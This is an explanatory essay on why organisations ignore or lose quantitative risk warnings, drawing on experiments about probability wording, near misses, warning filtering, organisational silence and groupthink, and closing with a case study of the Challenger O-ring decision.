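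In one scenario, ISIS holds three American aid workers hostage in Syria, and special forces have a plan to rescue them. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if they were there, a raid was "very likely" to succeed. The other half read 65% and 80% instead. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Other scenarios involved a drone strike and aid to local security forces.

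Numbers did not increase average support for action in any of the groups. Among 199 students at one college, who saw only the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 students saw all three scenarios in more and less promising versions, and the overall effect of numbers on support was close to zero (−0.10, p = 0.49). Numbers made these students clearly more cautious only in the version of the hostage scenario that the first college saw. Among 1,458 online workers, numbers reduced support by 0.45 points overall. The finding that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes largely from the hostage scenario.

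The version with numbers may also have described a riskier raid than the version with words. Friedman and colleagues converted each phrase into a percentage near the middle of its official range, so that "unlikely" harm to civilians became a 35% chance. But a review they cite found that people usually understand "unlikely" as 16%, "likely" as 69% and "very likely" as 85%. On those readings, the raid described in words had a 59% chance of freeing the hostages (0.69 × 0.85), while the raid described in numbers had a 52% chance (0.65 × 0.80) and was about twice as likely to hurt civilians. Participants could see the seven phrases arranged on a scale, which may have reduced the difference. If this difference explains the result, the experiment shows that readers given words can imagine a lower risk than the analyst meant.

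In these scenarios, the cautious choice was to hold back, but with most warnings, such as the boiler alarm, it is to spend money or shut something down. If numbers make officials wary of any proposed action and keen to learn more first, officials could delay precautions as well as raids. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether their participants were weighing the risks more carefully or were just reluctant to rely on numerical judgements.

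In their second experiment, participants estimated the probabilities themselves. Students at one of the colleges answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some chose from seven phrases and others gave percentages. Friedman and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Someone who is right 70% of the time would average 0.21 by always saying 70%, and 0.27 by always saying 95%.

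Officials who gave percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words, mostly because their estimates were more extreme. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the officials who used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for much of the difference, which was not statistically significant among those who scored better than the median. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the difference to between 6% and 11%.

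A leader who knows that analysts overstate their certainty has good reason to lower their probability estimates. If claims that an analyst rates 95% likely come true 70% of the time, treating the 95% as 70% is not discounting in the sense used here. But the leader would be wrong to lower the estimates of an analyst with a good record by as much.

### Why a lucky escape feels safe

Managers also learn about danger from what has happened to them, including near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led, in different versions of the story, to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. According to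 the journal's summary, *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought that a manager who had a near miss deserved promotion more than one who made the same decisions and failed only because of worse luck.

This matters for warnings because a near miss is often the best evidence of danger that an organisation will get before a disaster. Suppose a manager thinks a rocket design is equally likely to be sound or faulty. On each launch, a sound design has a 1% chance of disaster and a 2% chance of a near miss, and a faulty one has chances of 20% and 40%. The risk of disaster on the first launch is 10.5%, the average of 1% and 20%. If the launch is uneventful, the risk for the next one falls to 6.5%. If it is a near miss, the design is almost certainly faulty, and the risk rises to 19.1%. But a manager who records the near miss as a success, and knows only that there was no disaster, will calculate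 a risk of 9.5%, slightly lower than before the launch.

Misreading the evidence in this way may be only part of the explanation. In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had people run a simulated operation day by day, using estimates of how likely the vehicle's wheels were to be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses (Dillon and Tinsley supplement) and made riskier choices. Its members could sensibly have lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that they had not necessarily done so and that the same probability felt less threatening to them. They suggest that people calculate probability by following rules but feel risk through association, and that near misses bring to mind things turning out fine.

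If this is right, a manager could repeat the correct failure rate, believe it, and still take a risk that it does not justify. Testing whether the manager remembered or understood the rate would not detect the problem. Robin Dillon (later publishing as Dillon-Merrill, 2020) concludes that facts about a hazard's cost and probability may not be enough to make people act, because people who have had different near misses evaluate the same facts differently.

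*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why some near misses prompt people to act and others don't, using hazards such as hurricanes. It concludes, in a passage quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may interpret it this way and think "the house held", or may instead notice that a tree landed a few feet from the bedroom.

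Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of faults recorded in flight on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, so complacency is not inevitable. PreventionWeb recounts an earlier study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later, the needless evacuation had only a minor effect on residents' decisions.

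Tinsley has since written that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. This is plausible but, as with the burst boilers, it leaves out near misses that were not followed by a disaster.

### Getting legislators' attention

Participants in all these experiments were shown the information. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff tested whether politicians would choose to look at information. Working with a think tank, they emailed about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails gave expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. A control group got only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

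Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report that emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. They conclude that stories were at least as effective as expertise. Stressing economic rather than ethical issues made no difference. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI.

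Schiff and Schiff define engagement as clicking on the fact sheet or story, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. These are actions an office took, so they are better evidence of attention than survey answers. But a click doesn't show that the legislator believed the material, remembered it, or went on to do anything about AI, and the person clicking may have been an assistant. A legislator might also open a story out of curiosity and a fact sheet because a bill is coming up, and both count the same.

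The emails also compared stories with expert information in general rather than with a measurement of danger. Counting clicks would also not detect a difference that appears only overnight, as it did in Graeber's memory experiments.

Officials seem to want information about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local elected officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, and 52% said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI. Schiff and Schiff found that ethical and economic arguments worked equally well with both parties, but they sent their emails a year before ChatGPT was released, when AI was a minor topic in most legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking in the US as apparently bipartisan and examines how the issue became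 partisan. Legislators who now have a party position on AI may treat figures about it more as the Danish councillors treated the figures on private schools.

One field experiment came closer to studying actual decisions. Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a southern US state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of those who had heard a briefing with those who had not. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with him, presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. However, a trusted colleague's in-person briefing on next week's vote has advantages over an emailed statistic.

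### What low stakes and invented data leave untested

The Danish researchers told councillors that the figures were fictitious, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. They cite work suggesting that people with strong party loyalties treat factual survey questions as a chance to express an opinion, and might answer more accurately if more depended on it. Real stakes could therefore shrink the bias, but they could also enlarge it, because an official with a budget, a promotion or a past decision to protect has more reason to reject an unwelcome number. No experiment in this section varied the stakes to test which effect is stronger.

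It is hard to give officials realistic incentives. Vivalt and Coville chose not to reward accurate answers because they thought policymakers might be afraid of getting one wrong. The researchers instead offered chocolate or coffee and a chance to win a laptop. In Dillon and Tinsley's simulation, the students' pay depended on their performance, but they were not managers and no real equipment was at risk.

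Apart from the near-miss studies, little of this work concerned a danger that participants would have to pay to prevent. Councillors judged service quality, aid officials judged how well programmes worked, and the military students decided whether to take a risk that someone else had proposed. None of them had to fund a precaution in their own department based on a real failure rate. The councillors' difficulty with unwelcome figures would probably affect that decision too, but any estimate of how much it would change their spending would be a guess.

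In the surveys, participants also got the figures directly and answered within minutes. In practice, an official is rarely the first to see a number. An engineer may have measured it, a supervisor may have decided whether to pass it on, and someone else may have shortened it to fit on a slide.

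## Models of how organisations lose a warning

Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels of management, and each level passes it on 80% of the time. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8^5, or 33%, even though nobody in the chain has behaved unusually. For 90% of warnings to reach the top, each level would have to pass on about 98%.

When warnings can get lost on their way up an organisation, hearing none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a plant has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and its inspector reports every fault and never raises a false alarm. If only about a third of the inspector's reports reach the person at the top, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a fault only to about 7%.

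This calculation assumes that each level decides independently. If every level stops warnings for the same reason, such as a calculation that is hard to follow, then a warning that passes the first level passes them all, and 80% of warnings reach the top. A second route to the top also helps. If a bank's risk officer reports straight to the board, and that route works 80% of the time, the chance that the board hears the warning rises from 33% to 87%.

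Filtering can be useful, because people at the top can't read everything. The 1,000 boilers in the earlier example produced 18 real alarms and 98 false ones. Suppose each of the five levels passes on 80% of the real alarms but only half of the false ones. About nine alarms reach the top, six of them real, and the alarms for 12 cracked boilers are lost along the way. The manager at the top sees only that warnings are right two times in three, up from 15.5%, and may think the system works well.

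Whether the company gains from filtering the alarms depends on how much an explosion costs. If a replacement costs $10,000 and an explosion $50,000, acting on the filtered alarms costs $0.79 million in replacements and explosions, compared with $1 million for ignoring every alarm and $1.26 million for heeding every one. If an explosion costs $100,000, acting on the filtered alarms costs $1.50 million, more than the $1.36 million for heeding every alarm.

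A risk estimate can also shrink as it passes up an organisation. If each level reports a risk one fifth lower than the one it received, the boiler's 15.5% falls to 5.1% after five reductions. At 5.1%, a manager would be right not to spend $10,000 to avoid a $100,000 explosion.

If filtering is the problem, people near the bottom should know of dangers that people at the top do not, and the gap should grow with the number of levels. An investigator could check this by asking people at every level to estimate the same failure rate.

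### Reluctance to carry bad news

Supervisors sometimes fail to pass on a warning because they have come to regard the fault as normal (the normalisation of deviance). People also withhold warnings because they dislike delivering bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as an obvious punishment for the messenger or a history between the messenger and the recipient.

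People are also reluctant to pass on bad news to someone they will never meet. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if they had been lost. People returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the news was important. This pattern appeared in every city except Madrid. If it holds inside organisations, people will be most reluctant to pass on the most serious warnings.

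Messengers may withhold bad news to protect the recipient as well as themselves. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, participants were most reluctant to pass on bad news, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text or by email. Earlier work had stressed the messenger's wish to look good, but a private fear of upsetting the recipient fitted these results better. A boss's promise not to punish messengers would not remove that fear.

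Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who study management, use the term "organisational silence" for employees' widespread habit of keeping concerns from their superiors. Their NYU Stern article, *Sounds of Silence*, reports that employees tend to think speaking up would bring trouble and change nothing. It cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) points out that staying silent may make sense for an employee who expects a manager to react badly.

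That study was based on interviews with 40 full-time employees. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that 85% of them had kept quiet about a problem at work. This shows that silence is common, but the figure can't replace the 80% in the filtering calculation, because someone who has reported 50 concerns and withheld one counts as silent, as does someone who has never reported any. Estimating the filter would require knowing what share of warnings each person passes on.

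### Blame and credit

A manager may have good personal reasons to do nothing about a warning even if they believe it. The cost of a precaution is certain and appears in this year's accounts. If the precaution works, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented.

Suppose replacing the suspect boiler would put its manager over budget and cost them a $5,000 bonus, while an explosion would cost them $50,000 in pay. Suppose also that half of explosions happen after the manager has moved to another job and no longer faces that loss. With a 15.5% chance of an explosion, doing nothing costs the manager about $3,900 on average (0.155 × 0.5 × $50,000). This is less than the bonus, so the manager keeps the old boiler. The company needed the replacement, since it cost $10,000 and the company's expected loss without it was $15,500. Better evidence about the boiler would change the manager's decision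 only if it raised the probability of an explosion above 20%.

On this account, managers will take more precautions if they expect to still be in charge when the harm arrives, or if someone else's budget pays for the precautions. There is good evidence that people take less care when others will bear the loss. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) cites many studies that found lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans on. The evidence about how managers get credit for their decisions is weaker. Dillon and Tinsley found that people favour lucky managers over unlucky ones, which suggests that organisations may reward gambles that happen to work. However, the participants were rating a fictional manager and did not have to promote anyone.

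Fear of blame can also produce too many warnings. Hindsight makes disasters look predictable, so an official who might later face an inquiry has a reason to put every conceivable danger in writing. A needless memo does its author little harm. Readers who know this will justifiably give each memo less weight.

### Numbers gathered for show

Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organisations collect far more information than they use, and that incompetence alone does not explain this. Eight to Late's summary of their article, *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), quotes their description of people in organisations: "They ask for reports and do not read them."

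Feldman and March give several reasons why organisations gather information they don't use. The people who gather it are often not the people who use it, so they may aim for quantity. Decision-makers expect to be judged afterwards, so they collect material on every outcome they might have to answer for. People with a favoured policy supply slanted information, so a decision-maker would be "curiously unwise to consider information as though it were innocent". Most importantly, gathering information is a sign of competence. A thick safety report can reassure people that the company makes decisions properly, even if nobody consulted it.

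A quantitative warning could easily be overlooked in such a report. If the company had the failure rate measured to show that it monitors safety, publishing the figure achieves that purpose, and perhaps nobody has decided how high the rate would have to be before the company changed something.

Most monitoring data, like a smoke alarm, is useful only when something goes wrong, so an unread report doesn't prove that a company gathered the data for show. Stronger signs are that nobody responds when a monitored figure gets worse, that the company asks for the analysis after making the decision, or that the volume of reports rises with outside scrutiny while the number of decisions stays the same. Researchers could check all three from dated documents.

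### Shared denial

In the models so far, someone in the organisation still believes the number. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how a whole group could stop believing it, even though everyone saw it, nobody was punished for mentioning it, and each person was doing the best they could for themselves.

In the model, a group shares a project that may be sound or flawed. Everyone sees the same news about it, good or bad. After bad news, each person either faces it or forgets it, where forgetting includes explaining it away or just not thinking about it. Each person then decides whether to work on the project. While they wait for the result, people enjoy hope or suffer dread in proportion to what they expect. Then the result arrives:

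result for one person = θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

Here θ is the value of work, which can be negative if the project is flawed, and α is the share of a person's result that depends on their own work. A person's total payoff is this result, plus s times the result they expected while waiting, minus the cost of any work they did.

In an example with invented numbers, work costs 0.2 and is worth 1 on a sound project and −2 on a flawed one. News is good 90% of the time, α is 0.4, s is 0.75, and forgetting has no cost. In the case considered here, the news is bad.

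If everyone faces the warning, nobody works and everyone gets 0. Someone who forgets it while the others face it loses 0.2 by working and a further 0.8 (40% of 2), but gains 0.75 from hope, for a total of −0.25. So anyone who expects colleagues to be realistic does best to be realistic too.

If the others forget the bad news, they carry on working. Someone who faces the news stops working but still loses 1.2 (60% of 2) because of the others, and dreading that loss takes away another 0.9, for a total of −2.10. Someone who forgets too loses 2, plus 0.2 from working, but gains some hope. This hope is smaller than before, because a person who habitually forgets bad news knows that their memory of good news is right only 90% of the time. They expect 0.7 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), which adds 0.525 in hope and brings their total to about −1.68, so forgetting is now the better choice.

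| | Others face the news | Others forget it |
|---|---|---|
| Person faces it | 0 | −2.10 |
| Person forgets it | −0.25 | −1.68 |

Denial spreads because other people's denial makes the truth worse, and so more painful to think about. The same person working alone, with α equal to 1, would get 0 for facing the news and −1.45 for forgetting it. The group can thus ignore a number that every member would heed alone. Realism is also stable, so two firms with identical staff and identical news could respond differently, with one facing the news and the other denying it.

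If anyone who faces the news can leave the project without penalty before the losses arrive, the −2.10 becomes 0. Facing the news is then best whatever the others do, and denial disappears. It also disappears if leaving carries a penalty below 1.68.

Denial is also less contagious when other people's optimism helps. If work on a disappointing project still does some good, colleagues who ignore the bad news and keep working improve the outlook, which gives others less reason to deny the news. Bénabou calls this group morale and distinguishes it from groupthink, where persisting does harm. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, observed helpful overconfidence when they used easy and hard quizzes to manipulate people's confidence before a team task. Overconfident people worked harder, and their teams earned more.

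In a hierarchy, attitudes spread mostly downwards, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes usually do the manager less harm. The model also implies that a more frightening number may be less likely to be accepted. Worse news makes carrying on more harmful, which favours realism, but it also increases the damage that deluded colleagues do, which favours denial. When people's fates are closely tied, the second effect can be stronger, and a group that accepted moderately bad news may deny terrible news.

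The deniers in the example have an average payoff of 1.03 across good and bad news, compared with 1.40 for realists. They enjoy even the good times less, because they can't be sure the good news was real. Bénabou therefore thinks it worthwhile to protect dissenters in advance. Once everyone has committed themselves, someone who brings up the bad news only spoils their hopes, and they will not want to listen.

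### Do people in groups deceive themselves?

The model assumes that people believe things because they are pleasant to look forward to. Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2025), in *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes*, found that people were about as biased about a group's outcome as about their own, and that the bias came more from looking forward to a good result than from protecting their self-image. But Barron's participants, whose earnings depended on the colour of a ball, showed no such bias, so the assumption is still disputed.

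Experiments also disagree on whether bias spreads between people. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) asked people how well they had done on an IQ test, then let pairs with similar scores watch each other's estimates change. People responded much more to some of their partner's beliefs than to others, and their initial bias grew much larger.

Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Are Biases Contagious?*, found the opposite when people could talk. Their participants guessed whether a partner had split some money unfairly. Of those who had no chance to be selfish themselves, 42% thought so, compared with 62% of those who had the chance and could use an excuse. After an online chat with someone in the same position, this 20-point gap fell to 7 points. Chatting did not reduce the gap when participants had first read two opposing opinions about the partner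 (it was 10 points without a chat and 16 with one, but the difference was not statistically significant). Open discussion may therefore correct wishful thinking unless people have ready-made arguments for it.

Neither experiment tests Bénabou's main prediction, because the participants did not suffer from each other's mistakes. A direct test would give groups the same bad news and vary whether one member's overconfidence costs the other members money and whether those members can leave.

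Outside the laboratory, denial is hard to distinguish from bad incentives, since both lead people to carry on despite a warning. Cheng and colleagues separated them by looking at how people spent their own money. They used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to identify mid-level managers who traded or issued mortgage securities, then traced their home purchases in public records. If these managers knew that a crash was coming and kept selling the securities for their bonuses, they should at least have avoided buying expensive houses.

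From 2004 to 2006, the managers were more likely to buy second homes or trade up than lawyers outside real estate or stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders, and their homes did significantly worse as investments. Most of them apparently did not see the crash coming. This counts against the idea that they knew and didn't care, though Cheng and colleagues stress that false beliefs and bad incentives can reinforce each other. The researchers could not tell whether the managers had hedged their houses with other investments, and they accept that a sensible person with the same information might also have missed the bubble.

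The results also do not show that the managers caught their optimism from colleagues. Managers at firms whose shares later did badly made especially poor housing investments. This would be expected if denial spread within firms, but those firms may simply have hired more optimistic people. Enron is also ambiguous. Bénabou notes that its employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock and could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. That looks like denial, yet in the model an easy exit should have made them more realistic. Their jobs may still have tied them to the company, even though they could sell their shares.

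## Accident inquiries: the Challenger O-rings and the Fukushima tsunami estimate

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued that the joint might fail in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, collected the paperwork and questioned the people involved. Readers of its record can follow one warning for more than eight years, from a test in September 1977 to the launch.

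### A joint that opened under pressure

Each booster held its fuel in stacked steel cases. Where two cases met, the rim of one slotted into the other, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. A layer of putty kept hot gas away from the rings. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

In 1977, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, when it should have closed more tightly. If the first ring failed after the gap had widened, the second might no longer be touching the metal. Thiokol did not think this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, thought it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief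 signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Investigators found no reply to either memo.

In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The official who signed it later said that people had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

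On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings, which nobody had expected it to reach. The next flight's top-level review did not mention this. When the damage recurred in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5%. Then, after a flight in April 1985, engineers found that a ring in another joint, at the nozzle, had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, as the calculation had assumed it would.

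Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. This was supposed to bar further launches until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and his superiors in the shuttle programme apparently did not know that it existed. Five days before Challenger's launch, staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called this a clerical error, but Thiokol had proposed the closure while still looking for a solution, and Thiokol's Brian Russell said he did so because he was asked to.

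The warning also lost detail as it moved up through management, much as in the models of the previous section. In the coldest launch before Challenger's, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F, and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments. An 18-page briefing for Marshall's managers said that low temperature had made this more likely. At NASA's top-level review, the briefing was down to a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

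But headquarters did receive a fuller account in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall presented a list of every known case of O-ring damage, called for faster work on a solution, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the list alone should have stopped flights until the joint was fixed. Officials at headquarters, however, got the warning and the reassurance from the same people, who knew the joint better than they did. Lost information can explain why the officials had not heard about the cold, but they knew about the damage and accepted it.

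### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. This was alarming because of a test they had run in 1985. They had squeezed O-rings between metal plates, moved the plates apart as the joint would, and timed how long the rubber took to spring back. At 100°F it never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when they ended the test. Thiokol expected a joint's second O-ring to seal reliably only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

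The Presidential Commission reconstructed that evening from testimony. One Marshall manager on a 5:45 p.m. call heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while another on the same call heard only "some questions and issues". On a longer call at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

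Marshall staff had some reasonable objections. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. In two tests with cold gas, a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. And 53°F was only the temperature of the coldest launch so far, since no one had shown that the joint failed below it. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, replied that the soot from the 53°F flight had been far worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

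George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against its advice. By some accounts, Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said he was objecting to Thiokol proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. The senior manager, Jerry Mason, then said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching. Lund told the Commission that the company normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

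The officials with the final say never learned of the argument. Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, by phone that night that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the issue was settled and a matter for his own level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known. That may well be true, but he said it with knowledge of the accident.

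### The flights missing from the chart

During the evening, the managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings. Considering only the joints between cases, there were seven such flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread fairly evenly, so it seemed that damage could happen in any weather. The undamaged flights show otherwise. The following counts come from the flight table in the Commission's report:

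| O-ring temperature | Damaged | Undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four cold flights had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warm ones. The Commission counts 20 warm flights, but one lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect its O-rings. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 1 in 253.

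The leak check was another possible cause of the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and in February 1984 they raised the standard pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so damage caused by the higher pressure could look like an effect of cold. But of the 15 flights after the change, damage occurred on all four cold ones and on only 2 of the 11 warm ones. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 91, so the leak check does not explain why damage was more common on cold flights.

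The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a full reanalysis in 1989, and the University of Waterloo has used it to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. Using the 23 flights with known results, they fitted a curve of this type, called a logistic regression:

chance of damage = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × temperature))

The data determine a and b, and a negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. The three then estimated the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch, the chance was at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

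These estimates are much less certain than the link with temperature, because they extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest data point, 53°F. But if 13% is right, the launch would probably have succeeded, as Mulloy expected, and it was still a mistake. Waiting would have reduced the risk by 11 percentage points, so under the cost-loss rule the delay was worthwhile unless it cost more than 11% of the value of a shuttle and seven lives. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

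### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on displaying data, blamed the engineers' charts. According to VICE, he thought better slides might have persuaded the managers. AskTog, a software design website that reproduces charts Tufte supplied, goes further and claims that his version would have saved the astronauts.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, accusing him of finding fault without getting the facts right. They point out that the engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the soot of January 1985 and had not received it. The engineers also knew that the forecast temperature was far outside their experience, said so, and recommended against launching. In Robison and colleagues' view, this was what the engineers' profession required.

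Tufte's criticism of the chart has merit. A plot of every flight would have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F better than Boisjoly's photographs of soot did, and the flight records contained the necessary data. But nobody at NASA drew this plot either, and the Commission faulted both organisations for that. The plot would also have had no points below 53°F, so anyone demanding proof of failure at 31°F could have rejected it too. AskTog's certainty is unjustified because it depends on the untested assumption that the managers would have acted on a strong correlation.

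### One in 100, or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Commission and wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

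The safety officer for the launch range based his estimate on nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, because the record included the early faults of new designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. For the shuttle's main engines, an independent consultant put the probability of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and management at 1 in 100,000.

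The shuttle's 24 successful flights did little to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes was 0.99^24, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the lower one. The O-ring damage on many of those flights was much stronger evidence, and it suggested a higher risk.

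Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the joint had a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. He compared the joint to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Officials also relied on an erosion formula that Thiokol had fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice what the formula predicted, so erosion on the next flight could easily exceed the supposed maximum.

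It is unclear how much anyone at NASA believed the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman accepted that managers might have exaggerated for an outside audience, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reports his view that NASA had either misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. Some officials distrusted such figures altogether. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." A manager who held that view would have had little reason to check whether 1 in 100,000 was plausible.

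### Habit or gamble?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the launch and reached a less accusatory conclusion. She described a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. On her account, nobody at NASA or Thiokol decided to take a risk they thought unacceptable. They explained the first damaged ring, then used that explanation to accept the next one, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that they were right. The near-miss experiments described earlier found the same error in people who read about lucky missions. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan also blamed production pressure and deference to hierarchy.

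The other view is that the managers knew the danger and gambled. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, describes the Commission as concluding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That conclusion supports the charge of gambling only if the managers did know. If they only should have known, Vaughan may be right about how they failed to recognize the hazard.

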